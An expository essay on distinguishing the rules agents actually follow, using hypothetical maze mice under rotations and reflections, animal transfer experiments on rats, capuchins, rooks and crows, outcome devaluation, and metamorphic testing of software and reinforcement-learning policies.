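.  #  C     M  .  .        C  #  .       #  .  C       C  #  .
.  .  .     #  .  #        .  .  .       #  .  #       .  .  .
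M  #  #     #  .  C        #  #  M       M  .  .       M  #  #
```

Two more mice join the cheese-seeker, the corner-seeker and the move-repeater, which are the same as before. At each square, the wall-follower turns right if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns left, and otherwise goes back. It faces up at the start of the original maze, and its starting direction rotates or reflects with the maze. The distance-reducer takes whichever open step most reduces its straight-line distance to the cheese.

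In the original maze, all five mice go up, right, right, up. The table gives the number of moves each needs to reach the cheese.

| Rule | Original | Quarter-turn | Left-right reflection | Diagonal reflection | Cheese moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the cheese | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Go to the top-right corner | 4 | misses | misses | 4 | misses |
| Up, right, right, up | 4 | misses | misses | misses | misses |
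| Right paw on the wall | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Step that most reduces distance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The diagonal reflection leaves the top-right corner in place, so it cannot expose the corner-seeker. Of the other seven symmetries, only the one that changes nothing also leaves that corner in place. The diagonal reflection does expose the move-repeater, because it turns "up" into "right". The left-right reflection exposes both mice but doesn't distinguish them, since both end on the empty square at the top right. To find out which wrong rule a mouse follows, an experimenter therefore has to compare the wrong rules with each other as well as with the right one.

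The wall-follower passes every rotation, because "to the right of the direction of travel" turns with the maze. A reflection swaps right and left, so in the mirrored maze above, the wall-follower goes up into the dead end at the top right and comes back before heading for the cheese. Any two reflections of the square differ by a rotation, and the wall-follower is equivariant under rotations, so its route has the same length in all four reflected mazes, which is why it has two entries of 6. Testing this rule on all eight symmetries therefore reveals no more than testing it on one reflection.

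### Success, length and route

If the experimenter records only whether the mouse eats, the wall-follower has a perfect score in every column of the table. In a maze without loops it always will, given enough time, because following the wall eventually leads it down every corridor. The mazes in *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models navigate, are all of this kind. Counting moves is better, but it can also miss the rule. Suppose we take away the wall at the bottom right of the original maze:

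```
original       reflected

.  #  C        C  #  .
.  .  .        .  .  .
M  #  .        .  #  M
```

The maze now has one dead end on each side of the route. The wall-follower needs six moves in both the original and the mirror image, and its per-action accuracy, the share of moves that lie on a shortest path, is five sixths in both. (Arghal and colleagues use this measure for their language-model agent.) Only the routes reveal the heuristic. In the original, the mouse goes up, right, right, down, up, up. The mirrored route would be up, left, left, down, up, up, but in the mirror image the mouse goes up, up, down, left, left, up, because it again explores the branch on its right.

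The choice of measure can greatly affect how agents compare. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. In unfamiliar houses, these blind agents reached the target 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%). But they scored 62.9 to the sighted agent's 83.0 on a measure that also accounts for path length. The blind agents had learned to follow walls without being taught to, and they spent most of each episode close to one.

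They differ from the wall-follower in the table because they knew where the target was, and feeling along walls is a sensible way to get there blind. An inefficient route shows that a mouse isn't taking shortest paths, but it may still be heading for the cheese by some other method. Moving the cheese helps settle this. In the last maze of the table, the wall-follower walks past the turning to the cheese after one move, goes to the old location, and comes back. A mouse that knew where the cheese was and wanted it would have gone up twice.

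Averages can hide a rule even when the experimenter measures the right thing. Suppose a program generates random mazes and produces each one as often as its mirror image. The mirrored set is then another random sample from the same program. The wall-follower goes from four moves to six in some mazes and from six to four in equally many others, so its average does not change. The corner-seeker's success rate also stays the same if the cheese is equally likely to be in any corner other than the mouse's own.

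Pairing each maze with its reflection does not solve this if the analysis only tests whether the differences tend to be positive or negative. Arghal and colleagues apply such a test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to their paired grids. If the mazes have no preferred direction, the differences under reflection show no such tendency for any agent. It would be better to count how often the result changes in either direction, and compare that with how often it changes when the same agent runs the same maze twice.

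### A rule that passes every symmetry test

The distance-reducer matches the cheese-seeker in every column. Rotations and reflections preserve straight-line distances, so the step that most reduces the distance in the original maze becomes the step that most reduces it in the transformed one. If two steps tie, the mouse may choose differently in the two mazes, but in all sixteen training mazes either choice leads to the cheese in four moves. None of the eight symmetries can expose this rule, no matter how many mazes the experimenter applies them to.

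A dead end can:

```
.  .  .  .
.  #  #  .
M  .  #  C
```

The cheese-seeker goes up, up, right, right, right, down, down. The distance-reducer goes right, because that brings it from three squares away from the cheese to two. The only open step from there leads back to the start, which is further from the cheese. If the distance-reducer only takes steps that bring it closer, it stays where it is. If it always takes the best available step, it moves back and forth between the two squares indefinitely.

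This problem is well known in robotics. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes planners that treat the goal as the bottom of a slope and move downhill towards it. They are simple and fast, but they get stuck in U-shaped obstacles even when a path exists. One remedy is to add small random movements. These would eventually free the distance-reducer from a shallow trap, which would make it harder to recognise by success alone. Another remedy is to measure distance along open squares, by sending a wave outward from the goal. The values in the previous section, which spread out from the cheese sweep by sweep, measure distance in the same way. A mouse that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value is a cheese-seeker, so the cheese-seeker and the distance-reducer differ only in which distance they reduce.

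The maze with the dead end is not isomorphic to any of the training mazes. Rotating or reflecting it gives seven more mazes in which the distance-reducer gets stuck in the corresponding place. Comparing the mouse's performance across these mazes would show that rotation had no effect, but would reveal nothing about the mouse's rule.

A transformation that is not a symmetry can make the task harder. The new maze is larger and its shortest path is three moves longer, so a real agent might fail there because it plans badly. The experimenter can add a control in which the shortest path also takes seven moves but never leads away from the cheese. Even with this control, a detour may be harder to plan than a direct route of the same length. The locations of the failures can help distinguish bad planning from the heuristic. A weak planner should make mistakes in various places, while the distance-reducer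 always gets stuck in or around a square from which every open step leads away from the cheese.

### Features that move with the cheese

In the first four mazes of the table, the cheese is diagonally opposite the mouse's starting square, so a mouse that follows the rule "go to the corner opposite the one you started in" would reach it in four moves in each maze. Like the corner-seeker's target, this rule's target is fixed, but it is fixed relative to the start, which turns with the maze. *Lost in Aggregation* also always puts the start and goal in opposite corners. That is reasonable for a test of navigation, but rotating those mazes could not show whether a model was heading for the goal or for the corner opposite its start.

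The same thing happens with landmarks. Suppose the corner with the cheese has a red mark on the floor during training. When the experimenter turns the maze, the mark stays under the cheese. A mouse that seeks the mark passes the test under all eight symmetries, because the mark and the cheese are always in the same place.

To separate them, the experimenter has to create a cue conflict, breaking the relation that the symmetries preserve by moving the cheese without the mark or the mark without the cheese. The condition at the start of this section does not apply here, because the maze with the mark under the cheese and the maze with the mark elsewhere are not isomorphic. Instead, the experimenter works out what each rule would do in the new maze and checks that the results differ. The last column of the table shows a conflict between the cheese and its usual corner. The cheese is only two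 moves away in that maze, so difficulty is very unlikely to be the reason some mice miss it.

Cue conflicts are harder to interpret than they look. Researchers have for years tested image classifiers with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways these pictures can mislead. In some pictures one cue is barely visible, such as a keyboard shape that disappears under elephant skin, so a classifier's apparent preference for the other cue may only reflect how the picture was made. In a maze, the mouse must therefore be able to see both the mark and the cheese, and the two should be equally easy to reach.

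They also object to reporting only a ratio. A classifier that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Likewise, a mouse that goes to the cheese in 80 runs out of 100 and to the mark in 20 gets the same preference score as one that goes to the cheese in 8, to the mark in 2, and nowhere in particular in the other 90, even though the second mouse shows little sign of pursuing either.

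Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that a system may follow one cue in a conflict experiment because that cue is conspicuous, yet depend more on another in ordinary use. They removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. A standard image-recognition network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the local shape. Conflict experiments had suggested that networks of this kind rely mainly on texture.

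The equivalent for the mouse is to run the maze with only the cheese, with only the mark, and with the two in different places. If the mouse finds the cheese when there is no mark but goes to the mark when the two are apart, it can pursue the cheese, but the mark distracts it or matters more to it. If it wanders aimlessly whenever the mark is missing, it was probably relying on the mark.

A mouse may also want both. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example in a walled grid, where an agent takes a shortest path to a square x from every square. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square y a little and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path. Both explanations fit everything it does in that grid. Other wall layouts show that it does value y, and that it prefers y when x is at least eleven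 steps away and y is at most four. Setting x against y at only one pair of distances would have given a misleading answer, so it is worth varying the distances.

### Choosing a set of tests

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal what an agent values. The first is that some differences between reward functions do not affect behaviour in any environment, such as whether the cheese is worth 1 or 10 to a mouse that always takes the best action. The second, which they call experimental unidentifiability, is that the environments tried so far do not distinguish between the possible reward functions, which more experiments can fix. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that, in the setting it studies, behaviour in one environment cannot identify the reward but behaviour under different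 transitions can.

Amin and Singh also propose choosing environments by keeping a list of all reward functions that fit the behaviour so far, then picking the maze that will eliminate the most of them even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They show that this step-by-step choice needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

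Their method assumes that the agent acts optimally for some reward attached to squares, so wall-following is not on its list of explanations. The same approach works for heuristics if the experimenter writes the list by hand. For the five mice, the left-right and diagonal reflections together separate every pair except the cheese-seeker and the distance-reducer. The maze with the dead end separates all five by itself:

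| Rule | What the mouse does in the maze with the dead end |
|---|---|
| Shortest path to the cheese | eats after 7 moves |
| Go to the top-right corner | ends at the top right |
| Up, right, right, up | ends at the top left |
| Right paw on the wall | eats after 9 moves, having first entered the dead end |
| Step that most reduces distance | gets stuck in or around the dead end |

So one maze chosen to distinguish between the rival rules can be more informative than all eight symmetries. The symmetries are still useful because they keep the difficulty fixed, whereas a failure at the dead end may only reflect poor planning. It therefore makes sense to use symmetries to test for the rules they can expose, and cue conflicts or new obstacles to test for the rest.

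Software testers face a similar choice when they select metamorphic relations. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that finds shortest paths in a network whose links work in both directions. Swapping the start and the goal should not change the path's length. The wall-follower, which no rotation exposes, violates this relation in the table's original maze, where it takes four moves to the cheese but would take six from the cheese's square back to the mouse's.

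A correct program must satisfy such a relation, but a faulty one may satisfy it too. *GenMorph* (2023) counts those cases as false negatives and observes that a single relation can hardly avoid them. Relations also differ greatly in how many faults they detect. In *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021), researchers planted faults in a program for matching short DNA sequences. One relation detected 60% of them, another 36% and a third only 3%.

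Liu and colleagues found that variety matters more than number. They planted faults in five small programs and had students propose relations. On average, three to six relations of different kinds detected about as many faults as checking every output against the correct answer. Relations that tested the same property added little, just as a second rotation adds nothing against the wall-follower. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) turn this into a standard for thorough testing, which requires each input to go through at least a set number of relations that differ in what they require of the outputs. For mazes, this would mean putting each maze through several kinds of change, such as a reflection, a swap and a moved cheese, before adding more mazes.

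Three to six may be too few for a trained agent. The planted faults were small automatic edits to the code, made regardless of whether the program would still work. Training, by contrast, keeps the rules that succeed in the training mazes. If those mazes already come in every orientation, the move-repeater and the corner-seeker will do badly, and training will tend to eliminate them. The distance-reducer and the mouse that seeks the red mark will do as well as before, and further rotations cannot expose them.

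## Transfer tests in rats, apes and birds

Psychologists began running transfer tests on rats in the 1940s to find out what an animal learns when it learns a maze. Clark Hull held that it learns to make particular movements in response to particular stimuli, a view that Leising and Blaisdell also attribute to the earlier behaviourist John Watson. Edward Tolman held that it learns where things are and what to expect there. Both accounts predict the same run to the food on a familiar route, so psychologists had to test the rats in a new situation to tell the accounts apart. A transfer test creates one by keeping the structure of the training task and changing its surface.

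### The same place or the same turn

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) started each rat sometimes from the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and sometimes from the north. For the turning group, the food was always to the right of the choice point, so it was in the east arm on some runs and the west arm on others. For the place group, the food stayed in one arm, so the rats had to turn right from one start and left from the other. *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats* (Whyte, 2009) reports that every rat in the place group made ten errorless runs in a row, but only three of the eight in the turning group did so within 72 trials. Tolman's team concluded that orienting towards a place was "simpler and more primitive" than turning right (quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, Goodman, 2021).

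Packard and McGaugh (1996) tested whether a rat goes to a familiar place or repeats a familiar turn when both have led to food. They always started the rat from the same arm of the maze and put the food in the same side arm. After 28 trials, they started it once from the opposite arm. A rat that had learned to turn left would turn left again, away from the food's usual place, while a rat that had learned the place would turn right. Most rats went to the place. In a second test after another 28 trials, most repeated the turn instead.

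Before each test, some rats received an injection of lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons. It went into either the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for habits.

| Injection | Test after 28 trials | Test after 56 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No anaesthetic | place | turn |
| Hippocampus silenced | no preference | turn |
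| Caudate nucleus silenced | place | place |

The bottom right entry is the most informative. With the caudate nucleus silenced, rats that would otherwise have made the habitual turn went to the place, so they must still have known where the food was. Asem and Holland, in *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, describe the turning rule as an overlay on the place rule, not a replacement for it. The test identifies the rule a rat is following at the time, and a rat that makes the wrong turn may still know where the food is.

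The order in which the two rules take control varies more than the original result suggests. Asem and Holland repeated the experiment with 16 rats, using food as the reward. On the first test 12 went to the place, and on the last 13 made the old turn. But when they flooded the same maze so that the rats had to swim to a hidden platform, the order was reversed. After four trials, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another repeated the turn, and by the end of training 21 of 24 went to the place. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, used food and found no shift towards turning. Their first 12 rats split evenly after one week of training and again after two, and in another group of 16, a significant majority went to the place after three weeks.

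Eight of those twelve rats changed their choice between the two tests. If all twelve had chosen at random, about six would have changed, so a single test is weak evidence about an individual rat. Experimenters can't easily fix this by testing each rat many times, because the test offers no food and a rat that keeps finding none may learn to go elsewhere. Asem and Holland spaced their food tests further apart for this reason.

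According to Goodman, a room full of visible objects favours going to the place, while bare surroundings and stress favour turning. The effect of stress may help to explain how the swimming rats behaved. By 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle had concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. The outcome of such a test depends on the animal, its training history and the room, so it can't be generalised to all rats.

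### Place or direction

Starting from the opposite arm still leaves two explanations. If the food was in the west arm, a rat that goes to the old place and a rat that always heads west from the choice point end up in the same arm. Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews raised this objection in 1949 and moved the whole maze sideways to separate the two. Suppose a rat has learned to start in the south arm and turn left into the west arm. The experimenter can then slide the maze westwards until its east arm ends where its west arm used to end. The three rules now lead to these arms:

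| Change | Go to the old place | Head west | Turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | west | west | west |
| Start from the north arm | west | west | east |
| Slide the maze | east | west | west |
| Slide the maze and start from the north arm | east | west | east |

Each change leaves two of the rules in agreement, but any two of the changes together separate all three.

In Blodgett's experiment, rats that had to find a fixed place while the maze slid between two positions made more errors than any other group. Skinner and colleagues (2003) found that most rats never mastered this task. When the experimenters rotated the maze between trials instead of sliding it, rats learned to find the place as quickly as other rats learned a turn or a direction. Skinner's team suggested that the rats had not noticed the slide, because the room looks much the same from two neighbouring starting points. Whyte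 found the same difference between sliding and rotating in a water maze. She also trained 33 rats on a fixed turn and then moved the maze, and fewer of them went to the same place than headed in the same direction or made the same turn. Some of what Tolman's team counted as place learning in 1946 was therefore probably a habit of heading in one direction.

What counts as "the same place" depends on the reference point. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* describes an experiment in which Hamilton and colleagues moved a round swimming pool across the room after rats had learned where its hidden platform was. The review reports that adult rats tended to swim to the platform's old position in the pool, not its old position in the room. In *Preweanling Rats Solve the Morris Water Task via Directional Navigation*, Akers, Candelaria and Hamilton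 found that rats only 24 days old did not search the old position in the room either. Hamilton's team takes this as evidence that rats swim in a learned direction. The review offers another interpretation that predicts the same behaviour, in which rats locate the platform relative to the pool's wall and use the room only to work out the pool's orientation.

An experimenter can also rotate the maze instead of starting the rat from the opposite arm. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* describes doing this by turning a T-shaped maze 180°. The two methods are equivalent only if the arms look and smell alike, so the protocol includes cleaning the arms with ethanol after the rotation to remove scents that would otherwise move with the maze.

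*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* reports a rotation test that could detect reliance on scent trails. After four mice had learned the direct path to a water port, the researchers rotated only the floor for two of them. For the other two, they rotated the whole maze, then moved the port and a piece of wall to restore the original layout. All four still found their way, which makes a scent trail an unlikely explanation. The test does not rule out a memorised series of left and right turns, since the layout had not changed.

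Tolman's team tried to rule out memorised turns by blocking the route. *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish) describes rats that had learned an indirect path to food. When the team closed that path and opened a fan of new ones, 36% of the rats chose the most direct path to the food. But the only light in the room came from a small bulb just behind the goal box, so a rat could have chosen that path by running towards the light. The bulb stayed with the food just as the red mark stayed with the cheese in the earlier example. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) adds that several later studies failed to replicate the result, which few psychologists seem to know.

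### The diagonally opposite corner

In the cross maze, experimenters use a change of position to find out what a rat is seeking. Cheng (1986) assumed that rats wanted the food and used their mistakes to work out how they represented the box it was in. He showed a rat some food in a rectangular box, took the rat out and disoriented it, then let it dig for the food, which was now buried in an identical box. Each corner had a panel with its own pattern and smell, so the rat had enough information to find the right spot.

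```
A ------------- B
|               |
D ------------- C
```

When the food was near A, the rats often dug there, but they also often dug near C, the diagonally opposite corner. *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals* reports that every rat made a significant number of these errors. The two experiments whose results Hermer and Spelke (1996) redrew had only three rats each.

A rectangle has four symmetries: the half-turn, two reflections and the one that changes nothing. The half-turn carries corner A to C, and the reflections carry it to B or D. A rat facing A from inside the box has a long wall on its right and a short one on its left. The same is true at C, but at B and D the long wall is on the left. The errors are therefore consistent with a rat that remembers the wall lengths and distinguishes left from right, but doesn't remember the panels. If the rat didn't remember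 the lengths either, it couldn't tell the box from a square and would confuse all four corners. It would also confuse all four if it remembered the lengths but didn't distinguish left from right.

Cheng suggested that the rat has a "geometric module", a separate mental system that uses the shape of a space to work out which way the animal is facing and has no access to patterns or smells. Hermer and Spelke found similar errors in children between 18 and 24 months old. Critics have proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the rat stores a view of the box from the food's position and moves until what it sees is similar enough. The long and short walls take up most of that view, so the view from the opposite corner is a good match even though the panels differ. The rat would then need no separate system for geometry, and it might store far less than the full shape of the box.

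Diagonal errors are consistent with both accounts, because the two corners would be nearly the same under either a geometric module or a rough comparison of views. Either way, a rat that digs in the wrong corner is still looking for food, which we would miss if we recorded only whether it succeeded.

### A trap that no longer works

Mazes test whether an animal tracks a location. Researchers have tried to use the trap tube to test whether an animal tracks the effect of its own action. A transparent tube lies on its side with a reward inside and a trap in the middle. The animal can insert a stick at either end to push the reward. In the left drawing, pushing from the left gets the reward (o) out, and pushing from the right drops it into the trap.

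```
trap tube                inverted tube
                                  __
____________________     ________|  |________
             o                        o
________    ________     ____________________
        |__|
```

In their 1994 paper *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins that could already push a reward out of a plain tube. Over 140 trials each, three monkeys performed at chance and one learned to avoid the trap. The researchers then turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the reward and could not catch it. The successful monkey kept inserting the stick at the end farther from the reward. With the trap facing down, this rule always gets the reward out because the trap is in the middle of the tube, and a monkey can follow it without understanding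 what a trap does.

The inverted tube is a poor test of this, however. The reward comes out whichever end the monkey chooses, so even a monkey that understood traps would have no reason to stop avoiding this one. Silva, Page and Silva (2005) gave such problems to adult humans, who also tended to avoid a trap that could not work. Some apes and birds in later studies did stop avoiding the inverted trap, but this result is also hard to interpret, because they may have treated the inverted tube as an unfamiliar object and started over.

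Moving the trap is more informative than disabling it. If the trap is near the right-hand end and the reward lies just to its left, an animal that pushes from the end farther from the reward will push it into the trap. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, report that two of their chimpanzees learned the ordinary trap tube and that a second experiment ruled out a rule based on distance. They conclude that these two understood how the action led to the outcome. However, a rule such as "push the reward away from the hole" would also work with a moved trap, and it refers only to the tube's appearance.

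Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006) put two traps in one tube, with the food between them, so that a wrong choice always lost the food. They tested eight rooks, which do not use tools in the wild, and placed the stick in the tube beforehand so that the birds only had to pull. One trap worked, and the other had a cover that let the food slide across it. Seven rooks learned to pull the food away from the working trap. They also succeeded when the harmless trap had no bottom, so that the food fell through and the bird could eat it. But the working trap looked the same in both tubes, so a rook that had only learned to avoid its appearance would also have passed.

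The next two tubes left out the familiar working trap and combined the two harmless ones, the covered and the bottomless. In one tube, stoppers blocked both ends, so food could come out only through the bottomless trap. The other tube stood so low that food falling through the bottomless trap got stuck underneath, so the rook had to pull it across the covered trap. The two tubes therefore required opposite choices between the same two traps. Only one of the seven rooks solved both. If a guessing bird passes each test one time in twenty, the chance that at least one of seven passes both is under 2%, so that rook probably did not succeed by luck. The other six had learned something that worked in the first two tubes but not in both of the later ones.

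Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2009) gave a tube with two traps to six New Caledonian crows, a species that uses tools in the wild, and three learned to solve it. Those three still avoided the trap when the researchers removed incidental features that had accompanied success. They also solved a task with a trap in the surface of a table, which looks very different from the tube but requires the same choice. They failed when the tube contained a working trap and a hole that food could safely fall through. Taylor's team argued that simple associations could not explain all the results and that the crows may have reasoned about cause and effect.

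### Changing the food instead of the maze

All these tests change the surroundings but keep the reward as attractive as before. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter instead makes the food less attractive, leaves the surroundings unchanged and observes whether the animal still works for it. In a Markov decision process, this corresponds to lowering the reward for one outcome while keeping the transitions the same.

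In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Later, away from the lever, they let each rat eat one of the two foods and then injected it with lithium chloride to make it ill. Back at the lever, rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

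The lever delivered no food during this test. As *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) explains, if pressing still produced the disliked food, the rat could learn during the test that pressing has bad results, which would weaken even a purely mechanical tendency to press. Without food, the rat can press less only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. Psychologists call the behaviour goal-directed action if it changes in this test and a habit if it persists.

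Kosaki and colleagues combined devaluation with the cross maze. They trained 24 rats from one starting arm with chocolate pellets as the reward, then tested each rat twice from the opposite arm, once after an hour of eating ordinary food and once after an hour of eating the pellets. After ordinary food, 14 rats went to the place where they had been rewarded and 10 repeated the trained turn. After the pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 made the turn. This suggests that going to the place depended on wanting the pellets, and that rats fell back on the turn when they no longer wanted them. The rats might instead have been avoiding a place where they expected unwanted food, though Kosaki and colleagues consider that unlikely. Their second experiment supports the first explanation, because rats with damage to the hippocampus relied on the turn whether or not they had eaten pellets.

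"Turn" and "place" responses don't always correspond to habit and goal. *Cognitive and neural determinants of response strategy* reports that whether rats that repeat the old turn are sensitive to devaluation depends on how much training they have had. A rat may turn left because it expects the turn to lead to food it wants. In this report's terms, such a rat has the right goal but a poor rule for reaching it, and the cross maze alone would not distinguish it from a rat that turns left out of habit.

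Devaluation can show that a rat's behaviour depends on the outcome, but not how the rat finds the food. A rat that runs towards a lamp because food has always been next to it will stop running when it no longer wants the food, and so will a rat that knows where the food is. Moving the lamp but not the food shows whether the rat is following the lamp or knows where the food is.

A negative result can also mislead, so an experimenter has to make sure that an animal has learned about a change in value before concluding that it does not care. Balleine (1992) trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a new food, and then tested them hungry. Rats that had never eaten the food while hungry pressed no faster than before. This looks like a habit, but they apparently did not know how much more the food would be worth to them. Hunger did affect pressing in rats that had already eaten the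 food while hungry.

### Morgan's canon and the richer rule

When two explanations fit an animal's behaviour, many psychologists follow a rule that Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894. Morgan's canon forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it equally well. For the capuchin, it favours "insert the stick at the far end" over an understanding of traps. But the canon only helps to choose between explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well. They may still predict different behaviour in a new situation, and a good experiment can often create one.

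In some experiments on whether chimpanzees understand what others can see, the animals learned to take advice from a person who had watched someone hide food rather than from one who had not. Over many rewarded trials, they could have learned to follow a visible cue without understanding what either person had seen. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1998) proposed a transfer test in which a chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles with different coloured frames, one pair see-through and the other opaque, then choose between two people, each wearing one of the pairs. Frame colour had never predicted which person would be helpful, so a cue learned in the earlier trials could not guide the choice.

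Critics replied that a chimpanzee could pass without any idea of seeing, because it could have learned from its own attempts that anyone in the opaque goggles is bad at finding things. Most transfer tests are open to the same objection, since after the animal passes, someone can describe a somewhat richer rule that covers both the training and the test.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the richer rule also predicts the failures. For the crows, it does so rather well. "Move the food away from a hole" works in the first tube and on the table, where only one side has a hole. It gives no guidance when both sides have one, which is where the three crows failed. Taylor's team could answer that the crows reasoned about holes without having worked out that some are harmless, but that explanation and the rule make the same predictions in all of these tests.

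The successful rook is harder to explain in this way. A rule based only on the look of the traps can't account for success on both of the last two tubes, since the traps look the same but the correct one changes. The rule would also have to include the stoppers and the height of the tube, and the rook would have had to learn it within a few trials of seeing them. Such a rule is no longer obviously the lower of the two faculties. Morgan's canon doesn't settle the question, but testing the rook on another tube, where the stoppers or the height would mislead an animal following the rule, might.

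## Metamorphic testing of software, chess engines and learned policies

Software testers often can't tell whether a program's output is correct, because working out the right answer is impossible or impractical. A test oracle is any means of telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, and the lack of a usable one is called the oracle problem. The problem is extreme for chess engines because they play far better than any human. If an engine rates a position as slightly better for White, no human expert can reliably say that it is wrong.

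In 1998 T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu described metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs satisfy an expected relation, called a metamorphic relation. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each input.

### Relations between outputs

Suppose a program that computes sines returns 0.932 for an angle of 1.2 radians. A tester without a table of sines can't check this number, but knows that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. If the program returns 0.928 for π − 1.2, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

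Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the general definition. For a program that maps inputs in X to outputs in Y, a metamorphic relation is a relation R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, that any n inputs and their outputs must satisfy if the program is correct. The tester picks one or more source inputs (here 1.2) and constructs the follow-up inputs from them (here π − 1.2). For two inputs, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write the relation as an implication:

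r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs x and y satisfy the relation r_i, the program's outputs P(x) and P(y) must satisfy the relation r_o. For the sine function, r_i is y = π − x and r_o is equality. A faulty program may also satisfy the relation. For example, a program that returned 0.5 for every angle would always pass this test.

The symmetry tests for mice have the same form. There, r_i relates a maze to its rotated version, and r_o requires the mouse to do equally well in both.

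### Failing the easier task

A self-driving car may start so close to other traffic that no driver could avoid a crash, and checking whether a crash was avoidable may require solving the whole problem. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, do without this check by comparing how a policy does from two starting states, one of which is known to be easier. In their definition, state t relaxes state s if, for every policy started from s, some policy started from t succeeds whenever the first would under the same random events. For example, removing a car from the road relaxes the state, since a driver can always steer as if the car were still there.

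Let F(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If t relaxes s, then F*(t) can't be higher than F*(s). Now suppose that π fails more often from t than from s. Then

F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t),

so some other policy would fail less often from t than π does. The tester has found an avoidable fault without knowing what the better policy is.

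This test can expose the distance-reducer, the mouse that always takes the step that most reduces its straight-line distance to the cheese, and that no rotation or reflection can expose. In the right-hand maze below, the experimenter has removed one wall:

```
harder maze      easier maze

.  .  .  C       .  .  .  C
.  #  #  #       .  #  #  #
M  #  #  #       M  .  #  #
```

In the harder maze, the mouse has only one way to go, and every step happens to bring it closer to the cheese, which it reaches after five moves. In the easier maze, stepping right would leave it 2.8 squares from the cheese and stepping up would leave it 3.2, so it steps right, enters the dead end and gets stuck. The old route is still open, so the mouse could have avoided this failure. The corner-seeker passes this test because the cheese is still in its corner.

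Eniser and colleagues tried the method on neural networks they trained to play three simple games. In Highway, the player drives a car through two lanes of traffic, and the easier state has one fewer car. In LunarLander, the player lands a spacecraft, and the easier state has lower ground, which leaves more time to slow down. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and the easier state has a smoother surface. The changes have to be small because a policy that copes with heavy traffic is unlikely to crash on an empty road.

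Highway is simple enough for an exact method to work out which failures are avoidable. Averaged over eight runs, that method found 589 faulty states, and the relaxation test found 553 of them. Eniser and colleagues also ran a faster version that compares single runs with the same random events. It found 71 of 80 faulty runs, while a test that required the policy to choose the same action in the harder and easier states found only 40. Comparing outcomes works better than comparing actions here because a policy can act differently and do equally well. For example, a cheese-seeking agent in a rotated maze may take a new route that is as short as the old one. In LunarLander, at least half of the crashes checked were unavoidable, so counting all crashes would have made the policy look much worse than it was.

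Gimitest, the open-source tool that Gross and colleagues built, lets testers run such comparisons in many standard environments. In one demonstration, the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the easier state has the pole closer to upright. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy kept the pole up when it started at the larger tilt but not at the smaller one. Some of these may not be real faults. If the pole is already swinging back towards upright, a smaller tilt leaves less room to slow it down, so the supposedly easier state may be harder.

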